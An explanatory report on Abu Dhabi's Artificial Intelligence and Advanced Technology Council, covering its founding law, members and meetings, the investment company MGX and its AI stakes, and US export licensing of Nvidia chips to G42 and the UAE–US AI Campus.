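# Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council (AIATC)

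## What the council is, who sits on it and where it stands in the UAE's government

The Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council (AIATC) sets policy and priorities for artificial intelligence in Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven emirates of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, Ruler of Abu Dhabi and President of the UAE, created it in January 2024. His brother Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi and the UAE's national security adviser, chairs it. The other ten members include federal ministers, the heads of state investment companies and the chief executive of G42, an Abu Dhabi AI and cloud-computing company. Several members are involved in large AI deals through their other jobs, so it is easy to credit the council with something that a company or the federal government did.

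The UAE's constitution gives the federal government authority over a fixed list of subjects, including foreign affairs, defence and the currency, and leaves the rest to the emirates. Each emirate has its own ruler, laws and budget, and owns the oil and gas in its territory. Most of the country's oil is in Abu Dhabi, so the emirate can run and fund its own AI policy.

The AIATC is a body of the emirate of Abu Dhabi. Mohamed bin Zayed is both President of the UAE and Ruler of Abu Dhabi, and the Abu Dhabi Media Office, which publishes the emirate's official news, announced that he had issued the council's founding law as Ruler. Emirate laws open with the title "Ruler of Abu Dhabi", as in Abu Dhabi Government's *The Official Gazette* (2023). The procedure for federal laws is different, because as President he needs other institutions to agree before he can issue one. The preamble to UAE Government's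 *Federal Law No. (3) of 2024 Regarding the UAE Council for Fatwa* (2024) lists approval by the Cabinet and the Federal National Council, a largely advisory assembly, and then ratification by the Federal Supreme Council, where the seven rulers sit. UAE Government's *Federal Decree by Law No. (42) of 2024* (2024) shows that he used a shorter route for a federal council on education and community development, a decree-law with Cabinet approval.

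Summaries for foreign readers tend to blur the distinction between Abu Dhabi's government and the federal one. A notice from the UAE Embassy in Washington says Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed created the council as President. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Law Establishing the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, lists the law under "national" and "central government". As an Abu Dhabi law, it has no force in Dubai or the other five emirates.

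### The mandate

The announcement of 22 January 2024 made the council responsible for "developing and implementing policies and strategies" on research, infrastructure and investment in AI and advanced technology in Abu Dhabi. The council was to draw up plans and research programmes with local and foreign partners, and to help the emirate move towards an economy that no longer depends on oil and gas. According to Digital Policy Alert, it also plans financing, sets investment priorities and mechanisms for research and development, starts investment and research projects, and develops the digital infrastructure to support them. Both descriptions are of a planner and funder, and neither mentions licences, inspections or penalties. Press coverage that week added little, since The National's *President Sheikh Mohamed announces artificial intelligence council for Abu Dhabi* (2024) relied heavily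 on the text from WAM, the state news agency.

The law should be in the Official Gazette, the monthly publication in which, according to Abu Dhabi Government's *Policies and Legislations*, the emirate prints new legislation and the Ruler's decrees. It is not in the three editions that followed the month of the announcement. The February edition, Abu Dhabi Government's *الجريدة الرسمية* (2024), contains no laws but mentions Law No. 1 of 2024, which created a heritage authority. The Abu Dhabi Government's March edition contains one law, No. 4, on correctional centres, and its April edition contains none. The AIATC's law is therefore probably No. 2 or No. 3 of that year and belongs in the January edition. The description of the mandate here is based on official summaries, not the law's own articles. The summaries do not specify to whom the council reports, how it votes or how long its members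 serve, which such a law would usually settle.

Official descriptions of the council have since grown grander. In February 2025 the Abu Dhabi Media Office wrote that it had been "regulating, implementing, and developing policies and strategies" since its creation. "Regulating" was new to the description, and it is hard to see what regulating policies and strategies, rather than companies or products, would involve. When the council met later that year, Tahnoun said its core objective was to "develop and implement" policies and did not mention regulation, but "regulation" reappeared in October 2025. WAM went further in its report of a meeting on 6 October 2026, published in Al Bayan as *بحضور خالد بن محمد بن زايد.. طحنون بن زايد يترأس اجتماع* (2026). It described the council as the highest authority in Abu Dhabi for projects, investment and research in AI and advanced technology, responsible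 for setting the frameworks and priorities for them.

No known change in the law explains the new wording. The Ruler's resolutions of February and October 2025 changed the membership, and their announcements mention no amendment to the council's powers. Akin's *UAE President Issues Resolution Reconstituting AIATC* (2025), a law firm's note, repeats the word "regulating" but cites no legal basis for it. The 2026 phrase may be closer to the original law than it looks, since Digital Policy Alert's summary of that law already includes setting investment priorities and mechanisms. It may also describe the council's standing in practice, which is easy to believe given who chairs it. In either case, the phrase comes from the closing line of a news agency report, which is weak evidence of a legal power.

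### The members

The Ruler appoints the members by resolution. He named six in January 2024 and raised the number to nine on 12 February 2025 and to eleven in October 2025. No member had left by October 2026. The table gives the offices that Middle East AI News' *Two new members added to Abu Dhabi AI and technology council* (2025) listed at the time of the last change, with the titles of the two sheikhs added.

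| Member | On the council since | Other main office (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, chairman | January 2024 | Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi; UAE national security adviser |
| Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, vice chairman | January 2024 | Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi; chairman of the Abu Dhabi Executive Council |
| Khaldoon Al Mubarak, secretary general | January 2024 | Chief executive of Mubadala |
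| Jassem Al Zaabi | January 2024 | Chairman of Abu Dhabi's Department of Finance and of the telecoms group e& |
| Faisal Al Bannai | January 2024 | Secretary general of the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC); chairman of the defence group EDGE |
| Peng Xiao | January 2024 | Chief executive of G42 |
| Ahmed Al Mazrouei | February 2025 | Chairman of the Abu Dhabi Executive Office |
| Sultan Al Jaber | February 2025 | Federal Minister of Industry and Advanced Technology |
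| Mohamed Al Suwaidi | February 2025 | Federal Minister of Investment; chief executive of ADQ |
| Humaid Abushibs | October 2025 | President of the UAE Accountability Authority, the federal audit body |
| Ahmed Al Kuttab | October 2025 | Chairman of Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement |

Mubadala is a sovereign investor, a company that invests the emirate's money, as was ADQ (Abu Dhabi Developmental Holding Company). Al Mubarak, Al Zaabi and Peng Xiao also sat on the board of MGX, a technology investment company whose creation the council announced in March 2024.

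The council was small at first, with two senior members of the ruling family, the men in charge of the emirate's finance department, its best-known investor and its research agency, and the head of one AI company. The February 2025 resolution added two federal ministers and the official who runs the Executive Office, through which draft emirate laws must pass. The members added in October had more to do with how the government is run. Middle East AI News thought they were probably added to align policy with Abu Dhabi's technology plans, in particular its digital strategy for 2025–2027. That fits Al Kuttab, whose department handles digital government. It explains less well why the country's chief auditor was added, and the Ruler's office gave no separate reason for that appointment.

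When the council began, Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi forms AI and Advanced Technology Council* (2024) listed Tahnoun as chairman of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (the emirate's large sovereign wealth fund), ADQ, the conglomerate International Holding Company and G42. The man in charge of planning AI investment thus also chaired funds that could pay for it and a company that could carry it out. This overlap affects who can hold the council to account.

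### What happens at its meetings

Two meetings give some idea of the council's work. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's account of the earlier one names nine people present, the same nine as in the February 2025 line-up, so it took place between February and October of that year. They reviewed AI projects, investments and research in the emirate and discussed using the technology in public services. They also discussed investment opportunities abroad and how to attract leading AI companies and skilled people to Abu Dhabi. They received updates on projects at ADQ, ATRC and e&, all three of which were led by council members at the meeting.

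All eleven members attended the council's meeting on 6 October 2026, according to Al Bayan. The agenda began with developments at the UAE–US AI Campus, a data-centre site in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. It then covered AI research, the training and recruitment of specialists, support for open-source AI models, which outsiders can download and adapt, and finally the government's own shift to AI. Tahnoun told the meeting that Abu Dhabi aimed to help develop AI as well as adopt it, and that investment, research and foreign partnerships should build a scientific and technological base in the emirate.

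In both accounts the members review, discuss and hear updates. Neither account includes a vote, a sum of money or a decision with a date. The council may well take decisions that its press releases leave out, and it may have met on other occasions. But these accounts show what interests the council and provide hardly any evidence of what it has ordered. Coverage of the Abu Dhabi Executive Council, effectively the emirate's cabinet, is more specific. In The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026), the Crown Prince approves the expansion of a "liveability" strategy and a nurseries project.

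That Executive Council meeting, in September 2026, was also the first to use an agentic AI platform, software that can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. This is a small sign of the government's conversion to AI, which the AIATC reviewed three weeks later. The Abu Dhabi Government Digital Strategy 2025–2027 aims to create the world's first "fully AI-native government" by 2027, and the Abu Dhabi Media Office linked the October 2025 change of membership to that plan. The Arabic report of the 2026 meeting describes the goal as a government that relies entirely on AI. Neither text has criteria for when a government would qualify. The report on the October meeting also gave no progress figures, with the target year less than three months away.

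### The neighbouring bodies

Abu Dhabi already had bodies working in this field when the AIATC was created. The closest is ATRC, the emirate's body for applied research. ATRC's founding law, published in Abu Dhabi Government's *The Official Gazette* (2020), includes AI in its remit and sets out how it answers to the Executive Council. ATRC proposes the general policy for research and development in advanced technology and submits it, along with its budget and strategic plans, to the Executive Council for approval. It must also send the Executive Council a report every three months and have outside auditors check its accounts. Sheikh Khaled, now vice chairman of the AIATC, chaired ATRC's board in 2020.

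The formal mandates of the AIATC and ATRC overlap. Under the 2020 law, ATRC determines "the priorities of the sector" for research and development in advanced technology. According to Digital Policy Alert, the AIATC identifies investment priorities in much the same field, and its mandate also covers research. Al Bannai, who runs ATRC, is a member of the AIATC, and ATRC's projects were reviewed at the 2025 meeting, which suggests that the AIATC is the senior body. The Executive Council could easily formalise this, since the law lets it attach ATRC to any other entity, but the announcements about the AIATC mention no such transfer.

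ATRC's own work is more hands-on. On 12 October 2026, six days after the AIATC's meeting, it showed visitors a Tactica AI system that merges data from many sources to support decisions in defence, security and crisis management. The system is built on technology from ATRC's research centre, the Technology Innovation Institute. ATRC is an agency of the emirate, but the guests listed in Al Bayan's *حمدان بن محمد* (2026) included two federal ministers: the Crown Prince of Dubai, who is minister of defence, and Omar Al Olama, minister of state for AI.

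The Executive Council has the broadest remit of the emirate's bodies and keeps some powers that matter for AI. It approves public programmes and ATRC's budget. It also fills senior posts in the Department of Government Enablement. In January 2026, for example, it appointed the director general for government talent, according to Abu Dhabi Government's *الجريدة الرسمية* (2026). The Ruler created the department by a 2023 law. Its purpose, according to Emirates 24|7's *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, Mohamed bin Zayed issues*, is to supply other government entities with digital and staffing services, deliver digital services to the public and raise efficiency. The department would seem to handle much of the practical work of an AI-native government, with the AIATC in an oversight role.

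Only the Ruler can issue new emirate laws. A 2024 circular requires government authorities to get permission from the Executive Office before they begin drafting one, according to *Enhancing Local Legislative Governance*, a briefing by the law firm Galadari. If the AIATC wanted binding rules for AI companies in the emirate, it would presumably have to go through the same office. The office's chairman, Al Mazrouei, has sat on the AIATC since February 2025.

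At the federal level, Al Olama's full title covers AI, the digital economy and remote work. He is not a member of the AIATC, although two other federal ministers are. There is also a federal Ministerial Council for AI and Development, chaired by Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice president and deputy prime minister of the UAE and another of the Ruler's brothers. Its agenda looks quite different from the AIATC's, despite the similar name. Al Bayan's *منصور بن زايد يترأس المجلس الوزاري للذكاء الاصطناعي والتنمية* (2026) reports that at a meeting in mid-October 2026 the ministers reviewed "FedAI", a shared system that supplies federal ministries with AI assistants, along with staff training and a timetable for introducing the assistants. They then discussed tax legislation, stockpiles of essential goods, public health, cybersecurity and the birth rate. The Ministerial Council is a general committee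 of government that also manages the federal civil service's use of AI. The article does not mention investment in data centres or AI companies.

The Ruler makes the emirate's laws and picks the AIATC's members, and the AIATC sets the direction for AI investment and research. The Executive Council approves programmes and budgets, while ATRC and the Department of Government Enablement do the work in research and administration. Federal ministers handle federal departments and federal law. It is less clear who would prevail if the AIATC and the Executive Council disagreed. The phrase "highest authority" suggests that the AIATC would prevail on AI, but under the 2020 law ATRC's plans and budget still go to the Executive Council. The question may never have come up, because Sheikh Khaled chairs one body and is vice chairman of the other, and the Executive Council's secretary general, Saif Ghobash,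 attended the AIATC's October 2026 meeting without being a member.

The emirate's responsibilities are hardest to separate from the federation's in the case of the AI campus. The campus is on Abu Dhabi's land and on the AIATC's agenda, but it depends on relations with the United States, and foreign affairs are a federal responsibility. Tahnoun chairs the AIATC, which is an emirate council, and is also the UAE's national security adviser. When he discusses AI with American officials, it is not clear from his titles alone which government he is speaking for.

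## How MGX and G42 invest in AI companies and data centres

The council announced the creation of MGX on 11 March 2024, seven weeks after its own founding, according to the UAE Embassy's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). G42's longer text under the same title gives the details. MGX would invest in the UAE and abroad in data centres and other AI infrastructure, chip design and manufacturing, and AI models, software and their applications. It would invest alongside large foreign technology and investment companies. Tahnoun called it a "national champion" for the UAE.

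According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026), the idea for MGX dates from 2023, when Abu Dhabi decided after the launch of ChatGPT that it needed a dedicated vehicle for investing in AI. The council did not exist yet, and some of its future members may well have planned the company and then used the new council to present it.

Mubadala and G42 were MGX's "foundational partners". Mubadala had been a major investor in the chip designer AMD and had created the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries. With G42, it had already built up the data-centre company Khazna, a healthcare group and a satellite-data company. Mubadala also took a stake in G42 in 2020, according to SWFI's *Abu Dhabi Founds AI Investor MGX*. Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake own stakes in G42 too.

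Tahnoun became chairman of MGX and Al Mubarak became vice-chair. Four of the five directors also sat on the council. The fifth, Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, left Mubadala's direct-investment business to become MGX's chief executive.

### Whose money it is

The announcement did not specify the amount of MGX's capital or who would own its shares, and a founding partner is not necessarily a shareholder. SWFI wrote that MGX's funding was new capital from Abu Dhabi's government, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target* calls the company state-owned. That is probably right in substance, but G42 has private shareholders, so if it owns part of MGX, the state does not own all of it.

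Since 2026 MGX has also managed other investors' money. On 1 July it closed its first fund, MGX Fund I, with $49 billion in commitments, which are promises to pay when the fund's manager asks. The target was $45 billion. This was the first time the emirate had relied on outside investors for this purpose, according to *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026). MGX's statement, which Reddy reported in the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad, describes the investors only as institutions and private investors from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe. "The Gulf" could include Abu Dhabi's own state funds, so it is unclear how much of the $49 billion came from outside the emirate.

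Fund I is almost as old as MGX. It appears to be the partnership recorded as *MGX Fund ILP* in the public register of Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), the emirate's financial centre. The register lists *MGX Fund ILP* as a private limited partnership founded on 8 May 2024, two months after the council's announcement. Investors in such a partnership supply the money and normally leave the choice of investments to a manager, in this case MGX Fund Management Limited. The register also lists *MGX I CO-INVESTMENT LP*, a second partnership with the same manager and founding date. Co-investment funds usually put extra money into particular deals alongside the main fund.

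Bloomberg Government reported in February 2026 that MGX was aiming for more than $100 billion in assets. That September, ADGM reported more than $100 billion of "AI-focused capital" in the financial centre, which is a separate measure from MGX's target. Fund I made up about half of this capital, and the category also covered a reinsurance agreement. Dina (2026) pointed out in *Is Abu Dhabi's $100bn AI capital held or deployed?* that ADGM's release described the money as "deployed" in one place and as held by local entities in another. Held money may not have been invested yet, so ADGM's figure is a poor guide to how much Abu Dhabi has invested.

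### From the council's priorities to a deal

In principle, the council sets priorities, MGX's board chooses investments that fit them, and MGX provides the money directly or through a fund or partnership. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

Public statements describe the council's role in general terms. At its 2025 meeting, Tahnoun said the council's work included drawing up funding and investment programmes, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office. In the announcement of MGX, he said that Abu Dhabi's global AI investment strategy would guide the company. But there is no known case of the council ordering or approving a purchase by MGX. The media office said that members at another meeting, in October 2025, reviewed "updates" on AI investments in the emirate, which suggests that they heard about decisions made elsewhere.

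MGX's board is closer to the deals. At its first meeting it approved "several governance and financial matters", according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office, which did not specify them. Tahnoun chaired its third meeting of 2026 on 19 October, Al Bayan reported. The directors reviewed investments in Anthropic, Databricks and SpaceX, according to *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026). The board presumably approves MGX's largest investments, as company boards normally do, but the accounts of its meetings describe reviews of existing holdings and no vote on a particular deal.

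Payment is the best-documented step, although it is often unclear whose money MGX used. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East lists OpenAI, SpaceX, TikTok, Binance, Vantage Data Centers and Khazna among the 14 companies in Fund I. MGX manages the fund for outside investors, but Khazna was developed by MGX's own founding partners, Mubadala and G42.

The evidence that the council steers MGX is therefore mainly their shared membership. Tahnoun chaired a council meeting on 6 October 2026 and an MGX board meeting thirteen days later, and he could carry priorities from one to the other without a written instruction. MGX's commercial interests could also shape the council's priorities. The government presents the two as closely related, and the Abu Dhabi Media Office's news page for the council includes MGX's board meetings and its French data-centre project. This does not give the council legal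 authority over the company.

### What MGX has bought

MGX seldom discloses how much it invests in a deal, so most of the sums below are for whole funding rounds in which it was one of several investors. An investor that co-leads a round usually helps negotiate its terms and contributes one of the larger amounts. The table relies mainly on Varghese and on Ya Libnan's *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026). The entry for the 2024 OpenAI round comes from Akin's *Ruler of Abu Dhabi Chairs MGX's 2024 Year-End Board Meeting* (2024), and the Databricks entry comes from Combs's *UAE's MGX co-leads Databricks strategic funding round* (2026). Akin's title wrongly calls Tahnoun the ruler of Abu Dhabi.

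| Company or project | MGX's part | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, developer of ChatGPT | 2024: joined a $6.6 billion round. March 2026: co-led a $122 billion round | Preparing for a possible stock-market listing in October |
| xAI, Elon Musk's AI company | January 2026: joined a $20 billion round | Merged with SpaceX, which has since gone public and in which MGX has invested |
| Anthropic, developer of Claude | February 2026: co-led a $30 billion round at a $380 billion valuation. May 2026: joined a $65 billion round at $965 billion. November 2026: bought more shares in the public offering | Unrealised gain of about $20 billion on 19 November |
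| Databricks, which helps businesses build AI applications on their own data | August 2026: co-led a $5 billion round | Valued at $190 billion in that round |
| Isomorphic Labs, an AI drug-design company that grew out of Google DeepMind | By October 2026: joined a $2.1 billion round. November 2026: joined a $5 billion round | Developing its software and drug candidates |
| AI Infrastructure Partnership, with BlackRock, Microsoft and others | July 2026: completed the purchase of Aligned Data Centers, valued at about $40 billion | A further $5 billion committed to Aligned |
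| Campus AI, France | 2025: announced with Bpifrance, Mistral AI and NVIDIA. June 2026: second site announced | Up to 3 gigawatts planned |

MGX has backed three direct competitors, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, so it does not depend on any one of them winning. It took part in four of their funding rounds between January and May 2026, one each for xAI and OpenAI and two for Anthropic, which raised $237 billion in total. AI companies raised $416.6 billion in roughly the first half of that year, according to figures from the data firm Dealroom quoted by Ya Libnan, so the four rounds made up about 57% of the total. MGX probably contributed a small fraction of the $237 billion, since its entire first fund is $49 billion.

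At the French campus, by contrast, MGX is helping to develop new data centres. Its partners include Bpifrance, the French state investment bank, and Mistral, a French developer of AI models. The first announcement also named the chip designer NVIDIA, but Varghese and Ya Libnan mention only Bpifrance and Mistral in connection with the expansion. The 3 gigawatts figure is for planned computing capacity, not capacity already in operation.

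### The purchase of Aligned Data Centers

Aligned, based in Plano, Texas, builds and runs data centres for large cloud-computing companies. In 2025, a group of investors agreed to buy it from funds managed by Macquarie, an Australian financial group, and their co-investors. The deal was completed in July 2026. According to Telecompaper's *AIP, MGX and BlackRock's GIP complete Aligned Data Centers acquisition*, the buyers were the AI Infrastructure Partnership, MGX and Global Infrastructure Partners, which belongs to the American asset manager BlackRock. MGX and BlackRock are also members of the partnership, so each took part in the deal in two ways.

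The $40 billion is an "enterprise value", according to *BlackRock-MGX consortium commits $5bn for Aligned Data Centres after closing acquisition* (Rahman, 2026). Enterprise value is roughly the value of a company's shares plus its debts, minus its cash, so the buyers did not necessarily pay $40 billion. The published price does not show how they split the cost or how much of it was debt.

The partnership intends to invest $30 billion of its members' and other investors' own money at first, and up to $100 billion including borrowing, according to CFi.CN's *贝莱德财团400亿收购数据中心 追加50亿扩AI产能* (2026). If the buyers financed Aligned in the same proportions, they would have needed about $12 billion of their own money and $28 billion of debt. This is only an illustration, because a single purchase can have a quite different mix and Aligned may already have had large debts.

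After the sale the buyers owned all of Aligned's shares, and its chief executive, Andrew Schaap, stayed on. The company had 51 campuses and more than 6.4 gigawatts of capacity, including capacity at sites still being planned. By comparison, the UAE–US AI Campus is planned to have 5 gigawatts. Aligned's data centres are in the Americas, including Dallas, Atlanta, Chile, Brazil and Mexico, according to The Real Deal's *BlackRock, MGX investing $5B into Aligned Data Centers to supercharge growth* (2026). The extra $5 billion is mainly for expanding capacity.

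MGX co-owns Aligned. Together, the owners can replace Aligned's managers and decide where it builds. Whether MGX could do either alone, or block it, depends on the size of its share and the agreement between the buyers. Aligned's customers pay for the computing capacity in its buildings and the owners receive the profit, so owning the buildings does not give MGX the use of the computers inside them.

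### What the stakes give Abu Dhabi

The clearest benefit so far is an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on MGX's stake in Anthropic. An MGX spokesperson gave Bloomberg that figure, based on the closing price of $97.17 on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. The gain will change with the share price until MGX sells, and how much of it belongs to Abu Dhabi is unclear. If MGX holds some of the shares through Fund I, the fund's other investors will receive part of the profit.

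The size of MGX's stake in Anthropic is undisclosed, but it is probably a few per cent. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic, and those shares were worth more than $300 billion at the offering price of $83, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). This implies that the whole company was worth about $1.25 trillion at the day's close. MGX's gain alone would then equal about 1.6% of the company's value, and its stake also includes the unknown amount it paid.

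Varghese and Ya Libnan mention no right for Abu Dhabi to use Claude or ChatGPT early or on special terms as part of these deals. The only access right Varghese describes is Mistral's priority use of the French campus, where MGX and its partners are supplying the computing power.

The stakes may also help Abu Dhabi find partners for data centres at home. MGX has invested in OpenAI, the intended user of Stargate UAE, which is part of the campus in Abu Dhabi. Microsoft has invested in G42 and is a partner of MGX. Companies that already work with an investor are presumably more willing to build in its country, and Tahnoun said attracting them was one of MGX's aims. These ties don't prove that an investment was a condition of any project in the emirate.

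### Whether money buys influence

Critics of Gulf investment in AI worry that a foreign government could gain influence over companies whose technology matters for security. The concern is reasonable because MGX's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser and MGX has invested repeatedly in companies that need enormous sums. But investors usually gain influence through votes or board seats, and neither Varghese nor Ya Libnan reports that MGX has a board seat at Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI.

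Anthropic's rules leave little room for control by an investor such as MGX, which has only a small part of the shares. Under the company's filing to go public, a trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. Fortune reported in October 2026, in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, that a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, so all the other shareholders together could not outvote them on those matters.

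Investors can also put pressure on a company in ways that don't depend on votes. Amazon and Google, for example, rent computing chips to Anthropic and resell its models, as Lichtenberg notes. MGX could apply pressure by choosing whether to take part in a company's next funding round. That choice matters less for Anthropic now that it can sell shares to the public. It probably matters more for OpenAI, which by October 2026 had taken money from MGX six times and was still only preparing for a possible listing.

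## How Abu Dhabi obtains American AI chips

Abu Dhabi needs advanced AI chips, mostly from the American company Nvidia, to have computing power of its own. MGX's shares in OpenAI and Anthropic do not provide this. The US government decides who in the UAE may have the chips, and it has changed its terms several times since 2024. By late 2026 G42 could buy them without a licence, but only until April 2027.

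### How a chip licence works

An export licence is US government permission to send controlled goods to a foreign buyer. The exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, and names the goods, the buyer and the intended users. BIS weighs national security and foreign policy, including the risk that the goods will end up with someone else. It can attach conditions on where the chips go, who uses them and what the buyer must report. A decision can take months. The controls also apply when a company resells chips from a third country or passes them to another company inside the UAE.

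The UAE needed licences for AI chips because, until July 2026, it was in D:4, a group of countries to which the US restricts missile technology. According to the BIS rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), the most advanced chips formally need a licence for every destination. In practice, BIS enforces this only for certain groups of countries, including D:4, and for companies from Macau or from countries under an American arms embargo, such as China.

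China was the main worry in individual licence decisions. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported that licences for companies like G42 caused disputes in Washington, partly because those companies might serve Chinese customers.

### G42 and Microsoft

G42 removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from its operations before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, according to *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, an article on the technology news site TNW. G42 also moved computing work onto Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Microsoft took a seat on G42's board and gained the right to audit how G42 used the technology.

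The two companies attached an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement to the investment. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* says the agreement sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. The companies developed it in consultation with both governments. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, had joined the AIATC three months earlier, but neither TNW nor the embassy mentions the council in connection with the deal.

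It is harder to tell how complete G42's break with China was. Jacob Helberg, a US undersecretary of state who supports the chip sales, told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that G42 had cut its Chinese ties. He said this followed thorough checks, but he vouched for it only to the best of his knowledge.

### The cap that the US withdrew

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. The top tier could receive unlimited chips, the middle tier a capped number, and "countries of concern" none. The UAE was in the middle tier, according to a report by Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee. The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, and the staff estimate that this allowed the UAE three or four times as many advanced chips as before.

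The withdrawal ended the cap, but chip exports to the UAE still required licences because the country remained in group D:4. Two days later, the US and UAE presidents attended the unveiling of the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi.

### The May 2025 partnership

The text that the two governments published for the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership is short and gives no number of chips. In the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' version, *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, the US undertakes to "facilitate" cooperation, including a 1-gigawatt data centre in a planned 5-gigawatt cluster, which must meet American security standards. The governments also promised to make it easier for UAE funds to invest in the US and to set up a working group within 30 days.

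The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the campus, which G42 would build on 10 square miles of the emirate and run with American companies, using nuclear, solar and gas power. The department reserved the computing capacity for large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers. The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, which G42 is building for OpenAI with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Its first 200 megawatts were due in 2026.

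The yearly chip numbers come from press reports. TNW puts the limit for the whole partnership at 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year. The research group Epoch AI infers from reported agreements, in its data centre directory page *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, that G42, Oracle or the two together can acquire 100,000 a year. If both numbers are right, their share is a fifth and the rest would go to other companies, presumably American ones. Freifeld mentions only "hundreds of thousands" of chips in what was then a preliminary agreement.

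The UAE's ambassador in Washington says in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* that companies acquiring the chips must follow physical security and cybersecurity rules and undergo regular audits. The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the US, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

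### From single licences to an approved list

G42 did not receive its first large approval under the partnership until November 2025. G42 (2025) welcomed the approval as the move from planning to deployment. According to TNW, it covered 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300-class "systems". The first chips had arrived by May 2026, according to Al Otaiba, who did not give a number.

In late 2025, Crown Prince Khaled reviewed Microsoft's proposal to invest $15.2 billion in the UAE, about ten times its investment in G42, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office.

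On 10 July 2026 BIS changed the system. It took the UAE out of group D:4 and put it in A:5, which includes NATO countries and other close allies. This would normally have ended the licence requirement for AI chips altogether. BIS therefore wrote a special provision that keeps the requirement for the UAE and exempts only the following:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
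- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries
- G42 and its cloud company Core42, until 6 April 2027.

The change was narrower than early coverage suggested. The rule widens access to exceptions but keeps a separate restriction on advanced computing, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs explains in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*. Exporters must check that the final recipient and every end user are on the approved list, and still screen for sanctions and forbidden uses, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). BIS did not specify whether agencies of a single emirate, such as ATRC, count as government agencies of the UAE.

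MGX is not on the list and still needs licences, but BIS intends to review applications involving it "favorably". Other companies can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

BIS expects the new exceptions to spare exporters about 50 licence applications a year and values the saved paperwork at $950. But experts thought the chip access alone could be worth billions of dollars, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*.

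If G42 and Core42 have not become American companies by the April 2027 deadline, they must apply again to stay on the list. G42's executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, TNW wrote, citing Bloomberg. Another option is to form a new company in the US. G42 declined to comment on the talks. After a sale, one of the AIATC's members would run an American-owned company.

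### How many chips the campus would need

The power per chip is enough for a rough estimate of the number of chips at each stage. The first phase will likely use 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*. Its 200 megawatts would then provide 2 kilowatts per chip, including power for cooling, networking and the rest of the server. The table applies the same figure to the larger stages and compares the results with the two reported yearly numbers.

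| Stage | Chips at 2 kW each | Time to supply at 100,000 a year | Time to supply at 500,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, 200 MW | 100,000 | 1 year | About 10 weeks |
| Stargate UAE, 1 GW | 500,000 | 5 years | 1 year |
| Whole campus, 5 GW | 2.5 million | 25 years | 5 years |

The reported share for G42 and Oracle could therefore fill the first phase fairly quickly but would be far too small for the whole campus. The campus makes sense only if American cloud companies bring most of the chips, as the Commerce Department's description implies.

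The November 2025 approval is smaller still. If "systems" means single chips, 35,000 of them would use 70 megawatts, about a third of the first phase. Nvidia also sells the GB300 as a unit with two AI chips, in which case the total would be 70,000 chips and 140 megawatts. "Systems" is very unlikely to mean full racks of 72 chips, because 35,000 racks would hold about 2.5 million chips, enough for the entire campus. Peng Xiao said in January 2026 that the first deliveries would bring the initial 200 megawatts online. If so, some of the chips probably came under other approvals.

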